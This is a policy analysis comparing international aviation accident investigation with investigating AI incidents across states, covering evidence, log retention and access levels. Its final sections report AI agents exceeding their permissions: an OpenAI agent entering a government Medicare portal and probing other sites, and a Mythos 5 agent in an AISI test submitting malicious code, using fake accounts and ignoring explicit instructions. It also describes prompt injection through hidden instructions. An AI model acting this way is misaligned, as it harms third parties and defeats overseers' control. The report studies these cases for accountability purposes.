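In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. It ruled that Russia had failed to investigate the downing properly, an issue the Council case did not address. Eurojust, the EU's agency for criminal justice cooperation, has published a report for lawyers and prosecutors on the judgment, including the Court's approach to evidence. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Court, and said it would ignore the ruling.

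In September, five governments investigating the MH17 disaster were still asking for "full cooperation" in Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). By November, the disaster had cost the Dutch government more than €220 million, which it still could not recover from Russia, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026).

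Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have two cases against Iran over the shootdown of flight 752. They filed one at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, under a 1971 treaty on crimes against civil aviation (International Court of Justice, *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2023). They claim that Iran did not do enough to prevent the shootdown and then failed to conduct a fair and transparent investigation (VOA, *Four Countries Ask International Court to Hold Iran Responsible for Airliner Downing*). They also want compensation for the victims' families. Iran raised preliminary objections, and the court gave the four states until 16 May 2025 to answer them (International Court of Justice, 2025).

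Their other case is before the ICAO Council, under Article 84. Iran objected to the Council's jurisdiction, and the Council rejected the objection on 17 March 2025. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later, according to the Court's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). In an earlier Article 84 dispute, between Qatar and four Arab states that had closed their airspace to it, the Court took about two years to decide an appeal on jurisdiction alone. A state that objects at every stage can therefore delay a ruling on its conduct for a long time.

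| Flight | Proceeding | Main question | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | ICAO Council, Article 84 | Did Russia break the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft? | Decided against Russia in 2025; suspended during the appeal |
| 17 | International Court of Justice | Was the Council's decision valid? | At the merits stage in November 2026, according to Russia |
| 17 | European Court of Human Rights | Did Russia violate the victims' and families' rights? | Decided against Russia in July 2025; Russia rejects the judgment |
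| 752 | International Court of Justice, 1971 treaty | Did Iran fail to prevent the shootdown and investigate it properly? | Iran's preliminary objections pending in May 2025 |
| 752 | ICAO Council, Article 84 | Did Iran break the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft? | Iran's appeal on jurisdiction filed in April 2025 |

None of these cases has yet produced new evidence from Russia or Iran. The flight 17 decision concerned the missile, not the investigation, so it gives little indication of how the Council would treat a missing accident report. A state could bring an Article 84 case about a report that another state refuses to publish. But since the Council had never decided the merits of any dispute before 2025, it has never ruled that a state broke Annex 13.

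### What Amendment 20 changes

On 27 March 2026 the ICAO Council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 in response to investigations that states had stopped, or handed to other bodies, after suspected attacks on aircraft. Most of the amendment will apply from 23 November 2028.

Some of the main changes in ICAO's amendment are guidance that a state may ignore, according to the European Commission, which described the text shortly before its adoption. ICAO made the amendment sound stricter when it announced "new global standards" that would ensure investigations are not halted or compromised.

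| Change | Form | Can a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the investigation and publish the report, even after unlawful interference | A note that clarifies existing duties | Not without breaking the existing standards or notifying a difference |
| Give investigators unrestricted access to all evidence without delay | A standard with new wording | Not without breaking the standard or notifying a difference |
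| Send ICAO the final report for aircraft over 2,250 kg, instead of 5,700 kg | A lower threshold for an existing requirement | Not without breaking the requirement or notifying a difference |
| Delegate the investigation when there is a conflict of interest | Guidance | Yes |
| Invite ICAO or other states as observers | Guidance | Yes |
| Give the public verified facts promptly and keep families informed | Guidance | Yes |

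The duty to complete and publish an investigation is mostly a clarification. Stovold and colleagues read the amendment as an unequivocal statement that the state of occurrence must finish an investigation as well as start one. They also think it prevents states from using a criminal inquiry as a reason to suspend the safety investigation or withhold the report. A note in an ICAO annex explains a standard but is not part of it, so the binding force still comes from the older rules. Even so, the note will make it harder for a government that suspects a bomb or a hijacking to argue that the matter now belongs only to the police.

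This could also help when the suspected weapon is software. Thormodsson's *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* lists accidents caused by cyberattacks among the challenges for investigators and classes them as unlawful interference.

The amendment removes one word, "available", from the rule that gives investigators a right to "all available evidence". A prosecutor or an intelligence service could have used that word to argue that evidence under its control was not available to the investigators, but that argument should fail once the word is removed.

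The new wording mainly helps the authority running the investigation. An accredited representative from another state may also benefit, because evidence is easier to request once the lead investigator has it, but the change gives foreign governments no separate right. It also would not have given Kazakhstan access to Russia's military files after flight 8243, because one state's investigators have no power over another state's army.

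The new guidance on conflicts of interest encourages a state of occurrence with links to the attack to delegate the investigation to another state or a regional organisation, or to invite ICAO to observe. Even with no say in the conclusions, observers could tell other governments whether the investigators had looked at the relevant evidence. ICAO's announcement also covers perceived conflicts, so the guidance might extend to a state that owns the airline involved.

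A state can still opt out of the binding changes by notifying a difference, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). The exact wording also matters, but ICAO had not yet published a consolidated edition of the Annex when Stovold and colleagues wrote in May 2026. An earlier draft of the EU's position, in the EU Council's *Outcome of Proceedings* (2026), also mentions changes to the chapters on reporting.

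### A state that refuses to delegate

Suppose that in 2029 a country's air defences shoot down a foreign airliner over its capital. The government refuses to delegate the investigation and turns down ICAO's offer to send observers. Both refusals are lawful, because the amendment only suggests delegating the investigation and accepting observers.

The government must still investigate and publish. Its investigators have a right to the army's records but, as government employees, might not press hard for them. After a year they publish a report that blames a junior officer and barely mentions the commanders. Other states can append their comments. The government has followed nearly every binding rule, and the result is much like Iran's report on flight 752.

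If the investigating state published nothing, it would break Annex 13, as it already would today. Amendment 20 carries no sanctions, and it does not transfer the investigation to another state or release the recorders. The other states would have the same options they had in 2020.

Supporters of the amendment can reply that clearer duties make it harder for governments to stay silent. Stovold and colleagues accept that the amendment does not create an enforcement regime, but they expect it to make delay harder to justify. A government can now say that it has to wait for a trial, that the case involves national security, or that the evidence is unavailable. Without those excuses, it would have to admit that it had chosen not to publish. The guidance also gives other governments a list of specific requests to make, and the public can understand a refusal to admit observers much more easily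 than a dispute about procedure.

The reply is most convincing for governments that can be held accountable at home. India's Supreme Court, for example, could ask officials why they had not followed ICAO's guidance. A government that wants foreign airlines to keep flying to its airports may also want to avoid a public dispute.

This argument is less convincing for a government that has already accepted the damage to its reputation. Russia has continued to deny responsibility for flight 17 despite a criminal verdict, the Council's decision and a human rights judgment. Iran admitted within three days that it had fired the missiles, but probably because other governments already had evidence of a missile. Delay can also harm others while the government that withholds the report may lose nothing. Stovold and colleagues point out that a missing report prolongs uncertainty and raises costs for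 insurers, and families have to wait as well.

Nobody can observe the amendment's effect before late 2028. Until then, ICAO plans regional workshops that will bring accident investigators together with judicial and aviation security authorities. The workshops could matter as much as the amendment itself, because prosecutors and security services are often the ones who keep evidence from investigators.

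## What evidence does an AI incident leave, and which states hold it?

An AI incident usually leaves records with the company that built the model, the firm that deployed it and the people it harmed. The affected state can normally collect only the records its own people have. Those records tend to show the harm but not its cause.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The activity log is usually the most valuable record, because it can connect an instruction to the harm that followed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a complete log contains: the instructions, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its actions. One of the paper's examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An instruction hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, a technique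 called prompt injection. Public notices described what could happen, but investigators would need the detailed log to find out why the model followed the hidden instruction.

The developer and the deployer often have different parts of the log. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers. The providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send the program only a summary of the model's reasoning, so an investigator who seizes the computer finds the summary but not the full reasoning. Even the full reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

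Someone with access can also edit a log without leaving an obvious trace. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI-controlled machines, points out that existing logs were designed for debugging. They cannot prove who made an entry, what order the entries were made in, or that none is missing. A second record makes tampering easier to detect. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session and a separate runtime log, so an action that appears only in the runtime log suggests that someone altered the transcript.

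The system prompt contains standing instructions that a model receives with every request, and the tool settings determine which accounts and commands it can use. Together they can show that an agent followed its deployer's instructions, or that it had access it never needed. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. The deployer usually holds the prompt and tool settings and can change them in seconds. OpenClaw saves dated backups of its settings but does not permanently store the full text the model received at a given moment.

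Investigators need to test the exact model version involved in the incident. The developer has it, but a deployer may know only the model's name. The developer can replace a model without telling anyone, and tests on the replacement prove little about the original. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the version and settings that produced it. The developer can also take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one weight.

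Training and evaluation records can show whether the problem began in the training data and whether the developer's tests had revealed it before release. They last for years, but normally only the developer has them, and even the developer may not find the cause. After an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model overly flattering in April 2025, the company wrote that a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem.

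Developers also run safety monitors, programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. An alert can prove that the developer was warned, and when. A missing alert proves much less, because the monitor may have missed the misuse, or the developer, which usually decides how long to keep alerts, may have deleted the record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

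Investigators can use the affected system's server logs to check the AI company's account of what the agent requested and received, because the company does not control those logs. But the system's owner may overwrite them during repairs, and an agent that gained administrator rights could have deleted them.

Public traces include archived web pages and anything the agent posted online. Anyone can collect them, and neither the company nor the affected government can easily alter an archive run by an unrelated organisation. But these traces show only what was public, which limited the researchers who worked from archived pages in the Medicare portal case.

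### How quickly does the evidence disappear?

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar "order of volatility" for AI, starting with what disappears fastest:

1. The memory of the chips that run the model, which may be overwritten within a single request.
2. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any documents it looked up.
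3. Network traffic and tool commands on their way to other systems.
4. The memory of the computer that runs the agent program.
5. Saved logs of requests and responses.
6. The collection of documents that the agent searches, which changes as people add and remove files.
7. The agent's saved history of actions and its long-term memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer made the model.

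The first four are usually lost unless someone was already recording them when the incident began. The weights and training records last much longer, but the developer normally doesn't share them. The people harmed by an incident therefore often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

Companies' settings mainly determine how long saved logs last. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so a user who restarts a misbehaving agent two days later may destroy evidence. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse by business customers for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. It also deletes the temporary workspace where an agent runs commands once that workspace expires. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, after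 which data is deleted automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. A government that learns of an incident three months later may therefore find that nobody still has the log.

Some customers keep the log themselves. By August, Anthropic had begun to require data retention while OpenAI was looking for a way to avoid it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under the system in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer keeps the content, or at least the only keys to it, and OpenAI sees only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic has since announced a similar option in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, under which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and alerts go to their own staff.

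These arrangements protect confidential data, but they move the best evidence from the developer's home state to wherever the customer is. A third company, such as a cloud provider, can also be involved. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering Claude Fable 5, customers could use the model only if they agreed to share data with its developer.

The European Union has set minimum logging rules for high-risk AI systems, but companies do not have to meet them yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). According to Mondaq, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, including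 those used in critical infrastructure.

The rules also let the company decide most of what its logs contain. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that the law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years, but logs for only at least six months. An investigator could therefore have a good description of how the system should work but no record of what it did.

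### What can an investigator conclude at each level of access?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including the logs, system prompts and tool records, but not the model's internals. An investigator with black-box access sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Real cases often fall between these levels. For example, an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

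The paper compares the levels of access using an invented case, in which an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer has white-box access and traces the steering to corrupted training examples, a finding the paper rates as high confidence. The advisory firm has grey-box access and finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's files does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the firm's transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has black-box access and reaches a low-confidence conclusion. It can show a pattern of harmful advice, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in what people fed it, and the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

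Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested this framework on a set of real investigations. They also warn that white-box methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The investigator with the best access is usually the developer, which may also have the most to lose from the findings. A developer that blames the customer's settings could be right, but nobody with only grey-box access can fully check that claim.

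Even with full access, investigators may not find a single answer about which step caused the outcome. Mahale simulated an agent with four steps, of which only two affected the result, a search and a later action that followed the search nine times out of ten. One way to test a step's importance is to redo it, let the agent continue and see how much the result changes. But redoing the first step, which had no effect on the result, also reran the search, so the two steps appeared equally important.

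When Mahale then kept the original run's random choices for all later steps, the useless steps correctly scored zero, but so did the search in about one run in ten, even though it had affected the result. To interpret such a test, an investigator therefore needs a record of the random choices as well as the actions. Two reasonable methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs, because one identified the step that made the difference and the other identified the point at which the outcome was settled.

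### One incident in five states

This example uses a new set of five states. A company in state A builds a model and runs it on rented servers in B. A logistics firm in C uses the model in an agent that schedules insulin deliveries to clinics in D and E. The agent cancels a week of deliveries to both countries, and patients in both are hospitalized.

There are three plausible causes. The company in A updated the model on Thursday, an employee in C had just rewritten the system prompt to cut costs, and a supplier's web page may have contained hidden instructions to cancel orders.

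The table shows what evidence each state could obtain if it had power only over people and equipment on its own territory and nobody abroad cooperated.

| Evidence | A (developer) | B (servers) | C (deployer) | D and E (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The developer's copy, if it kept one | Stored data, perhaps encrypted | The firm's copy | No |
| System prompt and tool settings | Only what the developer's log contains | Stored data, perhaps encrypted | Yes | No |
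| Exact model version | Yes | A copy, perhaps encrypted | Usually only its name | No |
| Training and evaluation records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety alerts | Yes | No | Those the firm received | No |
| Clinics' server logs | No | No | No | Each has its own clinics' logs |
| Public traces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

D can prove when the cancellations arrived and which patients went without insulin, but it cannot tell which of the three causes was responsible. If D and E compare their records and find that the cancellations arrived in the same minute, they can largely rule out a fault at the clinics, but they still would not know what happened in A or C.

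C is better placed because it can see when the employee changed the system prompt, and its log may contain the text of the supplier's page. But C cannot properly test the Thursday update, because the developer may have updated the model again. A can compare the two versions, but if the firm in C chose zero retention, A may have no record of what the agent read. Investigators would probably need evidence from both A and C to establish the cause.

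B has the machines but may be able to do the least with them. The data centre's staff may not have the encryption keys to their customers' data, and seizing the equipment would not recover memory that had already been overwritten. Even the readable data may be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, lets some customers choose the region where it stores their content, but account details and usage data may be in another country, so one state could hold the text of a conversation while another holds the record of who took part.

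### How well do the aviation roles fit AI?

Some roles in Annex 13 have close counterparts in AI. The developer resembles the aircraft's designer because it understands the product best and can correct a fault in every copy. The deployer resembles the airline because it chooses the task, the settings and the staff who supervise the system.

| Aviation role | Closest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
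| State of design | The developer's home state | Good, but the developer often also runs the model for its customers |
| State of manufacture | The state of the firm that combines the model with tools | Loose, because the deployer often does this itself |
| State of registry | None | No state gives a model a nationality |
| State of the operator | The deployer's state | Good, if investigators can identify the deployer |
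| State of occurrence | Each affected state | Poor, because it has the harm but little of the evidence |
| State whose citizens died | Usually an affected state | The separate role matters less, because people are often harmed at home |

AI models have no equivalent of an aircraft's state of registry. This is a practical problem, because no government has the duties towards a model that a state of registry has towards an aircraft. Some governments keep lists of AI systems, but listing a system does not make a government responsible for it wherever people use it.

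*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes avoiding confusion over AI-controlled machines by dividing responsibility in advance among the model provider, hardware manufacturer, system integrator, deployer and site operator, with exactly one of them accountable for each type of incident. Annex 13 similarly puts one state in charge. If D and E both wanted to lead the insulin investigation, there would be no comparable rule for deciding between them.

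An aircraft crashes in one place, while a faulty model update can cause harm in forty countries on the same day. If each country counted as a state of occurrence, there could be forty investigations, each with a small part of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one failure across many deployments should count as one incident or many.

The difficulty is older than AI agents. Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, compared computer security with aviation and found that authority over internet incidents "cannot be easily defined". He proposed assigning each incident to the smallest body that covers all the countries and sectors involved, which could be an EU agency or a new international one.

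AI incidents differ most from air crashes in who controls the evidence afterwards. A crashed aircraft passes from the airline to the state of occurrence, but an AI developer, which may face lawsuits, keeps its model and logs and can go on changing the model. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that the party most likely to be liable also controls the main evidence. It recommends that courts penalise missing or altered logs, for example by assuming that they would have hurt the company's case. That would help only in a court with jurisdiction over the company.

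According to Mahale, EU law has since August 2026 required the provider of a high-risk AI system to inform the authorities after a serious incident before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. But the duty to keep logs does not apply until December 2027, so a company could leave the system untouched and still have no record of what the system did.

### Sharing copies

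An AI company can give identical copies of a log to A, C, D and E on the first day and still keep the original. No single government could then suppress the evidence, and each could have its own experts analyse it. A state that hands over a flight recorder, by contrast, no longer has it. Only China can release the cockpit audio from China Eastern flight 5735, because the United States kept no copy.

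However, a copy may omit the most important part, because the company decides what to export and may remove customers' personal data, trade secrets or entries that embarrass it. A digital fingerprint can show that D and E received the same file, but not that the file was complete when the company took the fingerprint.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* offers a measure of how complete the evidence is. Investigators take a sample of safety-critical events, list the pieces of information they need to reconstruct each one, and divide the number that are present and verified by the number needed. If ten events require eight pieces each and 76 of the 80 are present and verified, the score is 0.95. The paper calls for a score of 1 before a system's release, but a company could reach that by leaving the worst event out of the sample.

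The affected state can check better for missing entries, because it can compare the company's log with its own. If the clinics in D received 200 cancellations and the company's log shows 180, at least 20 are missing from the log or came from another source. But the comparison cannot reveal missing reasoning or instructions.

Developers have more reason to refuse to hand over copies of the weights, which would let the recipient run the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest instead letting investigators test the model on the company's premises or through a secure connection. The investigators would then depend on the company to provide the right version.

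### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the agent in the example had used such a model, D could run it on its own computers, examine its internal workings and repeat the tests as often as it liked. D would not need A's permission, and the developer could not withdraw the copy D had downloaded.

This is still less than full white-box access, because developers often publish the weights without the training data. The deployer may also have trained the model further. Experts in D could check for changes by comparing the fingerprint of the deployer's copy with that of the published weights, but they would need the deployer's copy.

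The activity logs are harder to find. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not normally see what other people do with them, so A may have no log to hand over even if it wants to help. The records may be on thousands of private computers and rented servers, and each user decides whether to keep any.

When investigators find the right computer, it may contain a lot of evidence. Gruber and Hilgert recovered conversations, commands and their results, and scheduled tasks from OpenClaw's files. Deleting a session did not erase its transcript, because the program only renamed the file. But D might have only an internet address from its clinics' server logs, and that address could belong to a rented server in a country with no other connection to the incident.

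## What do the 2026 incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic agents show?

In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI reached non-public files on an Australian government website. The following month, an agent run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. That agent used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. In each case, the organization that ran the agent had the activity log. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government, while AISI published a report a week after discovering the incident.

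### The Medicare portal incident by date

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing internally. Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI incidents, reported in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) that OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that belongs to the agency Services Australia.

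Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. These dates are in Canberra time, so some fall a day later than in American accounts.

| Date in Canberra | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
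| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am (9 September in the US) | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and other senior officials learn of the incident |
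| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |
| 29 September (28 September in the US) | OpenAI publishes an apology and a fuller account |

### How much of the delay was OpenAI's?

Senior officials learned of the incident about 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of that delay. It took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. Bot Mutiny gives 84 days before the email, rather than 83, because it counts from the American date of the incident to the Australian date of the email.

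OpenAI found the incident during a review of old training and testing runs, which it began after its agents hacked into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. It says it wanted to complete its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account. Annex 13 does not allow a state to delay notice for that reason. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

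The company also chose a slow route, writing to an address where members of the public report security problems. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister that same month and, according to the minister, did not mention the incident. Kwon explained that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their "technical counterparties", White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

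The other nine days passed on Australia's side. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and found the email on a Friday afternoon. After the weekend, its staff spent Monday and Tuesday confirming that the weakness was real. That accounts for the first five days. It is harder to see why the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for another four days, or why Services Australia waited until 22 September to ask for details even though OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email.

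Services Australia had also failed to notice the agent in its own system, although it needed nobody's permission to examine its servers. A security researcher quoted by Coker thought the most important lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government had taken to detect the incident.

Once officials knew about the breach, they could not control when the public would find out. The messages show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

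### Four accounts of what the agent did

Albanese did not describe the agent's method when he announced the incident. Within two days, Martin had compared Albanese's account with archived copies of the portal's code. Ministers later released OpenAI's original email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had used the websites in ways they were not authorised to.

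| Question | The prime minister | OpenAI's email | OpenAI's public account | The archived code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the agent get in? | It found a way around repeated refusals | It made the server carry out instructions, without an account or password | It gained non-public access and ran commands | The portal itself directed visitors to an open entry point |
| What did it read? | Non-public files | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Perhaps file names that the site had already published |
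| What did it write? | Data on a government server | A small test file | Files | Perhaps chart images that the portal created automatically |
| Did it reach personal records? | No evidence that it did | No evidence that it did | No | The code cannot show this |

OpenAI contradicted itself about credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. In the email it reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any, but less than three weeks later it said publicly that the agent had retrieved some. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that this might explain the government's alarm. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that believed the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

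The archived code supports part of what OpenAI said happened. If the portal sent every visitor to an entry point that needed no login, the agent would not have needed an account or password. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was still unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

But Martin wrote before OpenAI published its fuller account, and the open entry point does not explain everything in that account. A chart image that the portal produced for every visitor is a poor match for a test file that the agent created and then read back. The accounts may be partly compatible if the portal let the agent in and the agent then did things there that the portal's owners never intended.

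Each account also has a gap that the activity log could fill. Albanese referred to blocks that refused the agent's requests, but neither he nor OpenAI has explained what they were. OpenAI described its own records, which outsiders have not checked. The archive shows how the website worked but not what the agent requested. The copy of the code Martin links to dates from April 2025, fourteen months before the incident.

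Neither side appears to have released the log by early December. The documents that parliament received in November were emails and text messages. OpenAI may have shared some of the log privately, though neither side has said so publicly. The company offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" in its first email, and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said on 29 September that it had been constructive and open with the government since the disclosure.

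### What Transluce found in public records

Neither OpenAI nor the government controlled the public records of urlquery.net, a website that scans web addresses. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, searched those records and, Martin reports, found signs that AI agents had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites, Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library, in May and June. The agents had used recognised methods of attacking websites while trying to complete ordinary research tasks. Transluce linked them to groups of agents that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI.

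OpenAI replied that much of this activity seemed to overlap with cases it was already reviewing. That reply makes the attribution more credible but does not fully confirm it. Transluce later found similar, rudimentary attempts against websites of the US Education Department and Canada's national library and archives. Officials in both countries reported no sign of a successful break-in.

Transluce's findings are a useful check on how OpenAI decided whom to tell. OpenAI says its agents used four Australian government systems in June. It notified Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, and a New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It told the Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, around the time Transluce published its analysis and Albanese announced the Medicare incident. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said the institute's case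 fell below its disclosure threshold because the statistics the agents obtained seemed to be public. OpenAI also acknowledged that the agents had tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls.

The company has not published the threshold. Its explanation suggests that it gave more weight to what the agents obtained than to what they attempted. The institute would have had good reason to want reports of failed attempts, which can reveal how agents behave and where they are looking for weaknesses. By October OpenAI had also given notice about a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

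As with the ruthenium release of 2017, the public traces point to a likely source but not a cause, because the company still holds the agents' instructions and reasoning. The traces also don't show whether the agents that Transluce tracked had anything to do with the Medicare portal. OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked whether the incidents were connected.

### What the Australian government withheld

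Albanese ordered a rapid review of the incident, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents. It did not publish the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

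The findings might not have explained the agent's behaviour in any case. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the objective was to decide whether Australia's laws, government arrangements and information sharing were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident. The department worked with several other bodies, including Services Australia, which had left its portal open to the agent and then taken days to pass on the warning. Services Australia was therefore helping to review its own performance, which Annex 13's independence rule is meant to prevent in aviation.

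The government may have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report could show attackers how to enter other old systems, which the government has told its agencies to check for. When it announced the review, it was also seeking advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. But neither reason clearly justifies keeping the whole report secret. The government could remove technical details and still explain why a warning took nine days to reach senior officials.

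The explanation the public has came from parliament. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence, and the minister responsible for Services Australia released it on 23 November. As with the Air India crash and the American records of flight 5735, domestic institutions got more information released than any international rule did.

Australia also holds its own server logs, which may have recorded the agent's requests. The government has not said whether those records survived the 83 days before OpenAI's email. Services Australia did not respond to Martin's questions, and by late September the portal was offline.

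### The British test

AISI measures what new AI models can do, including whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. In late July it was running an exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards that normally block dangerous requests.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs, and it published these facts on 4 August.

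Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5. In the worst one, the agent failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and decided that an online software project might provide a way in. The project's developer had no connection with the test. The agent submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

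AISI was quicker than OpenAI, but its task was easier. It had one evaluation to examine, and its security team noticed the transfers while the tests were still running. OpenAI had to find its incident among what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

The institute had a conflict of interest too, because it was investigating an agent that it had run itself. Its staff had opened the internet connection. They had also mistakenly put the intended route to the answer off limits in the instructions for some versions of the exercise, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions.

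The UK was the deployer's state and the host state for the log, and the US was the AI developer's home state. The public does not know which country was the affected state, because the published excerpts leave out details that would identify the developer who was attacked. The omission protects a private person who did nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether that person's government ever learned of the attack.

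### Two reports on the same transcripts

UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises its work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account. A few researchers from each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw copies without the sensitive information. The two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so any agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is to review the transcripts separately.

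The institute's researchers tested whether the agent had attacked because it mistook the developer for part of the exercise. They took a summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access. It continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 such additions. They also added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

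Mythos 5 did much better when the researchers instead asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

If a government has only black-box access, its experts could question the model about the incident, receive sensible answers, and wrongly conclude that the model would not behave that way.

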